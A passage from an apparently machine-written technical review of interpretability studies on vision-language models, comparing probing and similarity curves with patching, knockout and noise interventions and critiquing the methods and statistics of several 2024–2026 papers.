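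Salazar and colleagues also varied only the picture and patched one group of positions at a time. They found both a direct route and a text-mediated route in Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. In Qwen3-VL-4B, patching three neighbouring layers together gave the same pattern as patching one. These checks make the routes more credible, but they don't test for an interaction.

### Moving a state from text into an image run

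Several studies have tested the related question of whether a hidden state produced by text still works when inserted into a run with an image. If it does, later layers can read both signals in a shared format. A shared format is not itself a joint computation, and it would also make it easier for the model to simply add the two signals.

In *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024) gave models five text examples of a task, such as "Persimmon: orange" for naming a food's colour. They recorded the hidden state at the separator before the last answer and patched it into a run that contained only a picture. The model then had to apply the task to the picture. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, with the layer chosen on separate validation examples.

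| Model | Text examples in the prompt | State from text examples | Image examples in the prompt | State from image examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 18% | 32% | – | – |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 9% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 18% | 51% | 43% | 31% |

With the picture alone, accuracy was at most 1%, compared with 14% for always giving the most common answer. The patched state came from a run without the picture, so the picture must have influenced the answer after the patched layer. States from the text-only models underlying LLaVA and Idefics2 worked at least as well, with accuracies of 37% and 52%. The format of the task state therefore seems to at least partly predate visual training.

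In another test, Luo and colleagues patched in a state from an instruction that conflicted with the question already in the prompt. When the instruction and the question were both about the contents of the picture, the model attempted the new task in 36% of cases, compared with 9% when the instruction was in the system prompt.

These results still don't show a joint computation in the logits. A picture of Greece could raise the scores of "Athens" and "euro", while the patched state raises the scores of all capitals. The sum of these effects would be highest for "Athens" even without an interaction. This additive explanation can be tested by measuring the lead of "Athens" over "Rome" with and without the patched state, which should be the same in both cases if the explanation is correct.

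Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* that models represent similar meanings close together whatever the form of the input. They tested this in Chameleon-7B with images containing two colours. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the states at one colour's positions with the vector for a new colour word minus the vector for the old one. They then asked the model which two colours the image contained. To guard against a general push towards the new word, they counted a success only if the model named both the new colour and the untouched one. At the best layers, the intervention succeeded in more than 80% of 48 cases.

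They found a similar effect with sound. In the audio model SALMONN, adding the difference between the vectors for two animal names to the hidden states for an animal recording shifted the answer to "Is this animal a mammal?" in the expected direction. This is harder to explain as repetition of the inserted word, since the answer is "yes" or "no". In both tests, later layers could use a word vector at a position that normally holds image or sound information. The tests don't show whether real images produce states in that format, particularly as the colour vector stayed fixed through all the remaining layers.

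### Different components and back-patching

A model could represent images and text in a shared format but process them with separate components. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared text and image versions of five tasks, such as counting the bananas in a list or in a picture. For each version, they looked for a circuit, here a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance when activations from another input replace those of all other components. Across Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, the text and image circuits shared few components. After correction for chance, the overlap was near zero at the positions holding the list or picture, 12% at the question positions and 38% at the last position.

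The researchers then swapped parts of the circuits between versions. Swapping the question or last-position components hardly reduced performance, but swapping those that process the list or picture did as badly as using random components. These swaps changed which components stayed active but didn't transfer the states they produced. The results therefore suggest that different heads do similar work on the question, but they don't show whether a state from the text run would work in the image run.

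They also observed that image states become more similar to the corresponding text states only in later layers, after much of the information has been passed on. To make the later states available sooner, they used back-patching, which records the image states at a late layer and inserts them at an earlier one in a second run. Accuracy on the image tasks rose by 4.6 percentage points on average, closing about 32% of the gap with the text versions. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen on factual recall to 17.8 for Pixtral on judging sentiment. Without that Pixtral result, the average would be about 3.7. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, the three models gained 3.2 to 4.6 points.

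These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because Nikankin and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and reported the best. Back-patching also gives the image states extra processing, which could improve accuracy regardless of their format. As a control, the researchers back-patched the text versions, and the gains were smaller in about 79% of comparisons. But the text versions often had less room to improve. Qwen already solved 99.2% of the arithmetic problems in text, compared with 67.6% in images. Repeating the back-patching reduced accuracy in all but one combination of model and task, so more processing doesn't help indefinitely.

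Changes in PaliGemma's image states before the middle layers have some effect on the output, although Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that these states hardly change across layers. Inserting early image states into the middle layers changed the output distribution more (a divergence of 0.89) than inserting them into the last layers (0.20), where few layers remain to use them.

### When the text comes before the image

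If the question comes before the image, the image positions can attend to it, and the model can combine the two signals there. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) studied this arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B with pictures of coloured shapes. They trained probes to tell from the hidden states at an object's image positions whether the question referred to that object. In Qwen, probe accuracy rose from about 50% in the early layers to a peak in the middle to late layers. It stayed at chance when the preceding text was empty or only described objects.

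The probe detects the marker only when a shape matches the question. A red heart has the marker when the question asks about red shapes but not when it asks about blue ones, and a green triangle has it in neither case. The image states therefore contain information that depends on both the picture and the question.

To test whether the model uses this marker, Song and colleagues averaged the difference between an object's states when the question referred to it and when it didn't. They then added this vector to the states of objects the question did not refer to, or subtracted it from those of the object it did refer to. In Qwen, this changed the answer as intended in about 60% of counting questions and nearly all yes/no and spatial ones. The vector also transferred between most pairs of tasks and worked on photographs. Random vectors of the same length did worse, although large ones could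 turn a count of 1 into 0 or "yes" into "no", apparently by damaging the object's representation. The researchers therefore excluded strengths at which random vectors began to work.

The question also strengthened the selected object's colour and shape in later layers. To see whether this affected the answer, the researchers froze that object's hidden states from a chosen layer onwards. Freezing reduced the lead of its colour over the other object's colour, whichever layer the freeze started from. But freezing stops all further processing at that object's positions, not just the strengthening of colour, and the paper doesn't report a matching freeze of the other object.

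Another of their experiments comes closer to an interaction contrast. Adding or subtracting a colour vector changed the answer scores over a much wider range at the selected object than at the other one, so the effect of changing the image states depended on the question. This doesn't show how models combine the two signals when the image comes first, because in that order the image states can't contain the marker.

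### Present at a text position but not yet combined

de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026), in *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?*, separate the arrival of visual information from its later use with text. They showed Ministral 3 (3B) nine pictures labelled with the made-up words "Rud", "Baz" and "Gip", three per label, and asked it to label a tenth. They then learned which directions in the hidden states best separated the classes.

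They describe a two-step circuit. At the image positions, the space that separates the classes shrinks from about 32 effective dimensions at the input to about 10 by layer 15, but still separates them with similar accuracy. At layer 16, attention carries this compressed information to the colon before each label. The table shows how blocking parts of the circuit affects the model's accuracy, which was 82.4% without intervention.

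| Removed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class-separating directions at the colon, layer 15 | −3.2 points |
| Class-separating directions at the image positions, layer 15 | −6.4 |
| Attention from the image positions to text, layers 15 to 16 | −5.2 |
| Class-separating directions at the colon, layer 16 | −11.4 |

Removing a random set of 128 directions at layer 16 lowered the score by 1.9 points. The results support the proposed transfer, but the comparison doesn't include removing the directions from both places at layer 15. If the losses added, removing both would lower the score by 9.6 points. A larger drop would suggest that either place can partly substitute for the other. Even then, the test would concern two copies of one signal, since both places hold visual information.

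Comparing correct labels with randomly assigned ones gives more evidence about whether the model combines the two signals. Up to layer 16, the visual information at the colon developed almost identically in both cases. In later layers, accuracy was higher with correct labels. The model had therefore brought the visual information to a text position before it made much use of the labels, which it needed to choose between "Rud", "Baz" and "Gip".

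## Studies that put curves and interventions side by side

Visual information can reach a position well before the model uses it, so a curve and an intervention can point to different depths in the same network. Five studies from October 2025 to October 2026 report both, four of them on multimodal models and one on a small image classifier. In each case the value of the intervention depends on whether it could have failed. For a hypothesis $H$, the strength of a result as evidence is the likelihood ratio

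$$\frac{P(\text{result}\mid H)}{P(\text{result}\mid \text{not }H)}$$

When a result would be just as likely if the hypothesis were false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result provides no evidence about the hypothesis, however large the effect.

### Visual evidence translated into language

Wu and colleagues used partial information decomposition to produce the curve in *How Vision Becomes Language* (February 2026). They computed the redundant, vision-unique, language-unique and synergistic parts of the information at every layer for six types of GQA question, with at least 900 questions per type. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, vision-unique information was highest at layer 0 or 1 and then declined. Language-unique information rose steeply from about layer 19 and made up about 82% of the total at the last layer. The researchers concluded that the model translates visual evidence into language representations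 and makes its decision there. LLaVA-1.6-7B gave almost the same curves.

"Language-unique" here describes where information is located. It covers information about the answer that is in the average state at the question positions but not in the average image state. This could be visual information transferred to the question positions, or information from the wording alone, such as which two options the question offers. The low vision-unique share at the last layer is weak evidence of translation, because the image positions aren't used after that layer and the model doesn't need to keep the answer there.

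To test the hypothesis, the researchers blocked the route from image to question in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B and repeated the decomposition. They predicted that vision-unique information would rise, because the evidence could not leave the image positions, and that synergy and the total would rise too. The table gives the last-layer values in bits, before and after blocking.

| Question type | Language-unique | Vision-unique | Synergy | Total | Predictions met |
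|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChooseRel | 21.48 → 23.14 | 0.72 → 0.85 | 0.85 → 1.07 | 23.20 → 25.20 | 3 of 3 |
| LogicalObj | 14.09 → 14.63 | 0.84 → 0.90 | 0.45 → 0.49 | 15.45 → 16.09 | 3 of 3 |
| QueryAttr | 27.98 → 30.63 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.25 | 29.02 → 31.93 | 2 of 3 |
| ChooseAttr | 13.73 → 13.27 | 2.33 → 2.47 | 1.85 → 1.76 | 19.18 → 18.77 | 1 of 3 |
| ChooseCat | 14.17 → 13.79 | 5.20 → 5.43 | 3.50 → 3.37 | 30.56 → 30.29 | 1 of 3 |
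| CompareAttr | 23.23 → 23.14 | 0.08 → 0.01 | 0.83 → 0.82 | 24.40 → 24.24 | 0 of 3 |

At least one of these predictions failed for four of the six question types. Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to compensation in tasks that depend mainly on language, or to robustness in tasks where both sources hold the same information. They still present the knockout as causal confirmation, but if such explanations can be added afterwards, almost no result would have counted against the hypothesis.

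They made no prediction about language-unique information, although their hypothesis depends on it most. If the question's words get their information by attending to the picture, blocking that attention should reduce language-unique information. Instead, it rose for three question types and fell by less than 4% for the others. The knockout stops information from passing directly from the picture to the question's words, so most of what they hold about the answer probably never came from the picture, unless the estimate tracks information poorly. Either way, the 82% is not good evidence of translated vision.

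The vision-unique column has a similar problem. LLaVA normally places the image before the question, so the causal mask keeps the image states identical with and without the knockout. The information they hold about a fixed label, $R+U_V$, therefore can't change. Yet the reported value rises from 0.87 to 1.00 bits on ChooseRel and falls from 0.34 to 0.27 on CompareAttr. The target may have changed, because the main text defines it as the task label but the appendix defines it as the model's score for the right answer, which a knockout can alter. The estimates may also be noisy. For the unblocked model, the synergy on ChooseCat is 3.30 bits in one table and 3.50 in another, a larger difference than the knockout produced.

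The paper's numbers are also inconsistent with its formula and its abstract. The formula sets the redundant part to the smaller of the two sources' individual contributions, so at least one unique part must be zero, but the tables list both as positive for most question types. The abstract reports synergy below 2% of the total, but in the table for LLaVA-1.5-7B it is above 2% for all six question types, including 11% on ChooseCat (3.54 of 31.99 bits). The evidence that the model hardly fuses the two sources is therefore weaker than the abstract suggests.

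Wu and colleagues measured the knockout's effect with the same statistic that had suggested the hypothesis. An independent outcome would have been more informative, but they don't report how the knockout affected accuracy. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* had earlier used knockouts on the same kinds of question and measured the probability of the answer, which fell sharply. That is better evidence that the question's words take up visual information. The transfer may be incomplete, though, at least for colours. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, exchanging image states near layer 12 of LLaVA-1.5 had the full effect on the answer, even though Wu and colleagues place the first stage of the transfer earlier, in layers 0–10.

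### Similarity curves and noise

*Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) compares two families of models. Cambrian and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT attach pretrained image encoders to a language model, while SOLO, EVE and SAIL learn to process images and text within a shared framework. Zhu and Wu used CKA to compare the average image and text states at each layer with those at the start. In the first family, the text states changed early and the image states later, whereas in the second the image states began to change in the early layers. They concluded that the first family follows a "text-first, vision-later" pathway and that the second adapts images and text to each other earlier.

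They then added Gaussian noise to the hidden states in layers 0–7 or layers 16–32 and measured accuracy on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images.

| Model | Accuracy without noise | Drop with early noise | Drop with late noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Vicuna | 66.5% | 13.4 points | 19.8 points |
| LLaVA-Mistral | 66.5% | 13.1 | 19.5 |
| Cambrian | 75.9% | 8.9 | 17.9 |
| SAIL | 70.1% | 20.6 | 11.5 |
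| EVE | 52.3% | 22.4 | 13.7 |
| SOLO | 67.7% | 24.1 | 10.9 |

The procedure does not force the two families to show opposite patterns, so the test could have failed. All six models showed the pattern expected for their family. If each model's larger drop were equally likely to occur in either range, all six would match expectations 1 time in 64. The families probably do differ, but not necessarily in how they combine images with text.

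Adding noise to hidden states can show that a model needs them intact at some depth, but not what it needs them for. EVE, for example, has no separate image encoder, so its early layers must recognise the objects in the picture. Noise in those layers would reduce accuracy even if the model combined the objects with the question much later. Adding noise only at image positions, or while the model answers questions without a picture, would help show whether the noise disrupts object recognition or the combination of image and text.

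The two ranges are also hard to compare within a model, since the early one covers 8 layers and the late one 17. In LLaVA-Vicuna, the drop is about 1.7 points per layer for early noise and 1.2 for late noise, so the larger total drop from late noise may come from the longer range. These per-layer figures are rough, because damage doesn't accumulate evenly across layers.

The ranges were the same for all six models, so they can't explain why the families differ. Differences in the size of the hidden states might explain it. Hidden states often grow with depth, at rates that vary between models, so noise of a fixed size can be relatively mild in one model and severe in another. Zhu and Wu don't say how large the noise was or which positions received it, whereas Liu and colleagues stated both in their study of hallucination. Zhu and Wu also didn't intervene on layers 8–15, even though they analysed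 attention there.

Their second intervention was based on that attention analysis. In the first family, attention from image positions to text was concentrated on a few tokens, which they call anchors. Masking such tokens reduced F1 on the hallucination benchmark POPE by 43 to 50 points in the first family, and by 31 points in EVE and 35 in SOLO. Zhu and Wu interpret the larger drops as evidence that visual processing in the first family relies on a small set of text tokens.

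The anchors may instead be tokens that any language model needs. Many models give a large share of attention to a few positions, called attention sinks, regardless of what those positions contain. The first token is the usual example. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) point out in *BOS Summary* that under a causal mask this token can attend only to itself, so it holds no information about the rest of the input. The model can still depend on it. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), removing the usual first token from a text-only model raised the validation loss from 2.69 to 7.56, roughly the difference between choosing among 15 equally likely words and choosing among 1,900.

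Zhu and Wu excluded special tokens from their statistics, which may have removed the first token, but *See What You Are Told* (2025) notes that sinks also form on commas and line breaks. The causal mask is another reason to doubt the anchors. If the image comes first, its positions can attend only to the text before it, which is usually the fixed opening of the prompt. Attention from image to text is therefore concentrated partly because few text tokens are available. For SAIL, the entropy in this direction was exactly zero, as it would be if each image position could attend to only one text token.

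The size of the losses also suggests general disruption. POPE has equal numbers of questions about present and absent objects, so random guessing gives an F1 of about 50% and always answering "yes" gives about 67%. Four of the five masked models scored between 36% and 45%, which is worse than a model that had only lost access to the image could do by guessing.

The missing control is to mask the same number of other text tokens. *See What You Are Told* includes such a control for image tokens. Stopping the text from attending to image tokens that act as sinks had little effect on performance, while blocking an equal number of random image tokens caused a significant drop. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) altered the keys of image sink tokens so that the attention these tokens had received moved back to the text sink, and the models'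 answers stayed the same. A token that attracts a lot of attention can therefore be indispensable, as the first token is, or make almost no difference.

### A classifier that counts squares

The clearest mismatch between decodability and use comes from a model that handles only images. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count between 1 and 10 black shapes on a grid, and it reached 100% accuracy. The model produces its answer from an extra position, the CLS token, which plays the same role as the last position in a vision-language model.

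The researchers trained linear probes to read the count from each kind of position. They also patched states between images that differed in the number of objects and measured the score for the donor's count minus the score for the recipient's.

| Position and depth | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the count? |
|---|---|---|
| Object, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| Object, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
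| CLS, middle layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS, final layers | Yes | Yes |

Patching contradicts two conclusions one might draw from the probes alone: that the CLS token determines the count halfway through the network, and that the object positions matter most at the end. The final-layer patching results tell us little, however, because the model uses only the CLS token after the last layer. Patching that token there must change the answer, and patching an object can't.

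The most informative test is in the middle layers, where Huang and Chang patched one object's state from a two-object image into a one-object image. The object appeared at the same place in both images, so the patch did not add an object, but the model's count still rose to two. A state that described only its own object would have left the count unchanged, so the patched state must have carried some information about the rest of the image.

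The claim that a probe could barely read this information is less secure. The probe had to distinguish ten counts, while the patch had to move the answer between only two. Suppose a state reveals only whether an image has one object or several. A probe would get every one-object image right and one in nine of the others, for an accuracy of 20%:

$$0.1+0.9\times\tfrac19=0.2$$

The same state could still be enough to change a count from one to two. Other patching results are consistent with such partial information. When Huang and Chang patched one object from a three-object image into an image containing only that object, the count rose from one to two but never reached three. A probe trained only on images with one or two objects would be a fairer comparison. More training data would also help, since the probes had to learn weights for 768 dimensions from about 750 images.

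The CLS token in the middle layers is a more convincing case of information that is readable but has no effect when patched, but the model may still normally use that information. Later layers still attend to the object positions, which hold the recipient's count, and may overwrite what the patch inserted. Huang and Chang propose that attention is still writing to the token at this stage. Blocking this attention after the patch would show whether the count already stored in the CLS token can determine the answer. They tested 20 image pairs in one model, enough to show that information can be decodable without being used, but not how often this happens in larger models.

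*From Perception to Integration* found a related pattern in four vision-language models. Properties such as an object's colour or position could still be read from the average image state in late layers, but exchanging image states there no longer consistently moved the scores towards the donor's answer. As in the counting model, image states unavoidably lose their influence at the very end of the network.

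### A three-legged ostrich

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (June 2026), Zhou and colleagues studied why models overlook edits to pictures that contradict what the models have learned. For example, they asked how many legs an ostrich had in a normal picture and in one edited to show three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of 197 normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones.

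The researchers trained a small neural network, or probe, at each layer to read the count from the hidden state at the last position, using photographs of other objects that the model had counted correctly. They then applied the probes to edited pictures for which the model gave the usual count instead of the true one. In 49.8% of these cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model, the probe assigned more than half its probability to the true count in at least one middle layer.

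A second curve measured how closely changes in the probe's reading matched changes in the model's answer scores. Between a normal picture and its edited version, let $u_p$ be the change in the probe's preference for the true count over the usual one, scaled by its standard deviation, and $M_p$ the corresponding change in the model's output. Apart from an adjustment for the topic, the researchers fitted

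$$M_p=a+\beta\,u_p+\varepsilon_p$$

The slope $\beta$ was 0.123 for layers 12–23 and 0.876 for layers 24–35. They inferred that the model can represent the correct evidence in the middle layers but uses it only near the end.

The 49.8% is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a case counted if any one of several layers met the threshold, and an arbitrary wrong count might also meet it fairly often. A suitable baseline would be how often the probe favoured a number that was neither the true count nor the usual one. The probes' high accuracy was measured on ordinary photographs, and they may be less reliable on edited pictures.

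Zhou and colleagues tested whether late states affect the answer by replacing the last position's state in the normal run with the one from the edited run, one layer at a time. They measured how far each replacement moved the logit difference towards the edited count.

| Where the state was replaced | Average shift in the logit difference | Share of the final value |
|---|---|---|
| Before layer 27 | 0.067 | 22% |
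| After attention in layer 27 | 0.227 | 75% |
| After the MLP in layer 27 | 0.223 | 74% |
| After the last layer | 0.301 | 100% |

The last value had to equal the entire effect of editing the picture, so some increase with depth was certain. But the method did not require more than half the effect to appear in one attention step, with almost no contribution from the MLP that follows. This result also agrees fairly well with the second curve, where coupling becomes consistently strong from about layer 25. The end of the coupling curve is also fixed, because the probe at the last layer reads the state that produces the answer. The depth where strong coupling starts is more informative, and it varied from 59% of the network in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 77% in LLaVA-v1.6. The researchers patched only the 3B model.

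The patching results concern only the last position, so they don't support the broader claim that earlier states have little influence on the answer. Exchanging all the image states before the first layer would also produce the full 0.301, because the picture is the only difference between the two runs. The image evidence could therefore affect the answer from the start, but most of it reached the last position at layer 27.

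The patches also do not explain why a count that a probe can read from the hidden states does not determine the answer. A shift of 0.301 multiplies the odds of the true count over the usual one by only 1.35. The edited picture had little effect on the model, and most donor runs also gave the usual count, so the patches could track only a weak signal. A more direct test would select the cases where the probe reads the true count in a middle layer, remove or strengthen that information there, and measure whether the answer scores change.

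Zhou and colleagues also transplanted layers from a copy of the 3B model that they had fine-tuned on edited pictures. Replacing the middle layers raised accuracy from 11.6% to 24.3%, while replacing progressively more layers from the end raised it to 65.2%. These results show which layers can hold a correction learned in training, but the original failure may arise elsewhere.

Another experiment blurred the pictures in twelve benchmarks. On RePOPE, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% at the strongest blur, but answers that stayed the same at every blur level were still 93.3% correct. That figure could not have shown a loss, because an unchanged answer keeps the score it had on the sharp picture. The useful measurement is the share of unchanged answers, which averaged 32.2% across the benchmarks for the 3B model. This suggests that many of its answers don't depend on fine visual detail.

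### A right answer that patching did not restore

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, studied errors on POPE in LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The logit lens, applied to the last position, ranked the correct answer first in at least one middle layer in 74.5%, 91.0% and 68.5% of the errors, respectively. This suggests that the models often represent the right answer and then lose it. To test whether this middle-layer signal affects the output, Zhang patched in states from another question that the model had answered correctly. Patching whole layers corrected 0 of 50 errors in LLaVA, 0 of 44 in Qwen and at most 1 of 50 in InternVL3. Zhang concludes that the signal is not causally active.

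That conclusion doesn't follow, because Zhang chose only donors whose correct answer differed from the recipient's. On a yes/no question, the donor therefore gives the same answer that the recipient wrongly gave.

| Recipient's correct answer | Recipient's wrong answer | Donor's answer | Answer a working patch favours | Answer counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
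| No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Zhang reasonably excluded donors with the same correct answer, so that a patch could not simply transplant it. But the remaining donors have no evident way to produce the result that counted as success. A patch that transferred the donor's answer perfectly would leave every error in place, and a patch after the last layer would have to do so. We should therefore expect near-zero success rates whether or not the model uses the middle-layer signal, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1.

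Other studies have avoided this problem. Lietzow and colleagues scored a patch by whether it moved the recipient towards the donor run's answer. *From Perception to Integration* did the same and compared each matched donor with a control donor that shared the recipient's correct answer. If the matched donors move the scores further towards their own answer than the controls do, disruption alone can't explain the difference. Zhang could have used a similar design by patching states from "no" questions into runs that correctly answered "yes".

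The choice of donor also explains an apparent conflict with *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (October 2026). In that study, models saw cards describing several items and had to select a combination that met every condition, such as a budget. Gemma-3-27B read every fact correctly from individual cards but found a valid combination of eight items in only 19.75% of cases. Replacing states in failed runs with the corresponding clean states restored correct decisions, though the range of layers where this worked varied between models. The donor supported the right decision, so a patch could supply that decision. For the same reason, a successful patch at a late layer doesn't show where the failure began, and the researchers explicitly don't interpret it that way.

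Zhang's null result is imprecise even by the study's own standard. The study treated flip rates below 5% as noise, but the upper 95% confidence limits are 7.1%, 8.0% and 10.6%. With no flips, the study would need at least 72 pairs to bring the limit below 5%. Zhang also reports no flips in 12,600 runs that patched individual attention heads in Qwen, but the stated design of 21 layers, 3 positions, 32 heads and 50 pairs would require 100,800 runs.

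The curve may also reflect a bias toward "yes" rather than information from the picture. Zhang reports that the lens found the correct answer in 95–100% of cases where the model wrongly said "no", but in fewer than 5% of cases where it wrongly said "yes". A lens that always returned "yes" would give the same pattern, because "yes" is correct whenever "no" is wrong. LLaVA's results fit this explanation almost exactly. Of its 200 errors, 148 (74%) were wrong "no" answers, and the lens found the correct answer in 74.5%. The other models fit less well. In Qwen, the lens also found the correct answer for 18 of 42 wrong "yes" answers. Checking how often the lens returns "yes" when the model correctly answers "no" would show how much of the signal depends on the picture.

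One of Zhang's proposed remedies gives similar evidence for LLaVA. Adding the lens scores from layer 12 to the final scores corrected 122 of 142 errors where the lens had found the right answer and the model had said "no". It corrected none of the 51 errors where the model had said "yes". It also corrected 6 of 7 wrong "no" answers where the lens had not found the right answer. A general push towards "yes" would produce all of these results. It would also turn some correct "no" answers into errors, and Zhang doesn't claim an overall gain in accuracy.

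One attention head in InternVL3 was an exception to the null result. Patching head 2 in layer 20 corrected 13 of 50 errors, and 16 of 50 in a second sample, so the effect is unlikely to be an artefact of choosing this head from many. Patching a different head in the same layer corrected none. But random noise of the same size corrected 7 of 50, not quite significantly fewer than the real patch ($p=0.056$). The donors favoured the wrong answer, so the patch can't have corrected errors by copying the donor's answer. The head evidently affects the decision, perhaps partly because disturbing it weakens whatever supports the error.

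### Agreements and clashes

Two of the studies appear to agree that Qwen2.5-VL can hold the right answer at the last position without outputting it. Zhou and colleagues have the stronger evidence, because their probes had to pick one of nine counts, which a general preference for "yes" can't explain. Their patches also showed when visual information reached the last position, whereas Zhang's patches could not distinguish a signal the model uses from one it ignores.

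The two studies of LLaVA-1.6 seem to disagree about the early layers. Wu and colleagues describe the image states as losing vision-unique information there, while Zhu and Wu find that they stay close to their starting geometry. Both could be true, since states can keep their overall geometry and still lose a small component that identifies the answer. Neither intervention resolves this, because one study measured changes in the information estimate itself and the other added noise without separating image from text positions.

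| Study | Hypothesis from the curve | Result of the intervention | Agreement or clash | Could the test have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The model translates visual evidence into language | Blocking the route raised language-unique information for three of six question types | Clash | Yes, and most question types missed at least one prediction |
| Zhu and Wu, noise | The two families combine images and text at different depths | The families were vulnerable in different layer ranges | Agreement on depth, but not specifically about combination | Yes |
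| Zhu and Wu, masking | Visual processing relies on a few text anchors | F1 fell by 31–50 points | Unclear without masking other text tokens | Hardly, if the anchors are tokens every model needs |
| Huang and Chang, middle layers | The CLS token holds the count, and object positions barely do | Patching objects changed the count, and patching the CLS token did not | Clash | Yes |
| Huang and Chang, final layers | Object positions hold the count | Patching them had no effect | Clash | Hardly, because the model reads only the CLS token |
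| Zhou and colleagues | The correct count is readable early but affects the answer late | Most of the edit's effect reached the last position at layer 27 | Agreement on depth | Yes for the jump at layer 27, no for the final value |
| Zhang | The middle layers hold the right answer | Patching whole layers corrected at most 1 of 50 errors | Apparent clash | No realistic chance of a different result, because the donors favoured the wrong answer |

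## How interventions mislead, and the controls that help

The patches in *Encoded but Disconnected* had little chance of correcting an error, because every donor favoured the wrong answer. Better donors would fix that experiment, but some problems arise with any choice of inputs.

### States that no input produces

Altering a hidden state reliably shows how a model normally works only if the altered state resembles states the model reaches by itself. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether three methods meet this condition in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The first adds the average difference in hidden states between two conditions. The second replaces a state with its reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds hidden states from learned features. The third,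 distributed alignment search (DAS), trains a direction or subspace so that patching only that part of the state produces a chosen answer.

They measured the gap between natural and altered states with the earth mover's distance. For two sets of $N$ states, this is the smallest average distance the points of one set must travel to match the other:

$$\mathrm{EMD}=\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|h_i-\hat h_{\pi(i)}\|$$

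where $\pi$ pairs each natural state $h_i$ with one altered state. Two samples of natural states are also some distance apart, so the distance between natural samples served as the baseline. All three methods exceeded it.

Mixing parts of two natural states can produce a state that is not natural. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centered at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box with sides parallel to the axes avoids this problem.

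Even exchanging a whole state can create a combination of states that no real input would produce. The patched state occurred in the donor run, so its own distance from natural states is zero, but the states around it come from a different run. For example, if the image positions encode a yellow strawberry while the word "strawberry" still encodes "blue", no single picture would have produced both. To detect this, an experimenter would have to measure the distance from natural states again in later layers, at positions that receive information from both.

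Whether an unnatural state matters depends on the claim. If a matrix $W$ ignores a change $v$, then

$$W(h+v)=Wh+Wv=Wh$$

and the change can't affect a claim about the matrix's output. Grant and colleagues extend this idea to all the layers after the intervention and call such changes harmless. They add that a change can leave the final output alone and still distort a claim about the steps in between.

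A change is harmful when it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. In one of their examples, a unit computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The natural states are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit outputs zero for all four. Adding the difference between the class averages (A minus B) to the first class B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. This makes the network answer "A", although the two units that normally signal class A stay at zero. The experimenter sees the expected answer, but the network computed it through a pathway that no natural input uses.

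Some side effects appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of this network, a context signal must normally exceed 1 to produce a third answer, C, but after the intervention 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested only weak context signals would see the expected "A" and miss the change.

As a remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS. They average natural states that have the intended properties to get a target $h_{\mathrm{CL}}$, and penalise patched states that differ from it:

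$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CL}}=\tfrac12\|\hat h-h_{\mathrm{CL}}\|^2-\tfrac12\cos(\hat h,h_{\mathrm{CL}})$$

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing the intervention's accuracy. In a synthetic task, training only on a modified version of the term reduced the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting subspaces transferred better to classes they had not been trained on.

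The remedy applies only to interventions with a trained part, so it can't help with knockouts or zero ablation. Even for interventions with a trained part, an average of natural states may be unnatural. For example, if the states form a ring, their average lies in the empty centre. Grant and colleagues also say that a smaller distance only lowers the risk, since it doesn't separate harmful changes from harmless ones. For most of the experiments on vision-language models, the practical advice is to report the distance next to a natural baseline and repeat the intervention in several contexts.

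### Components that make up for a removed one

Removing a component may change little because others take over its function. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described this in language models, where removing one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which would have been an obvious explanation because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

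Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same when they removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes. The repair was usually partial, varied widely between prompts, and sometimes exceeded the original effect.

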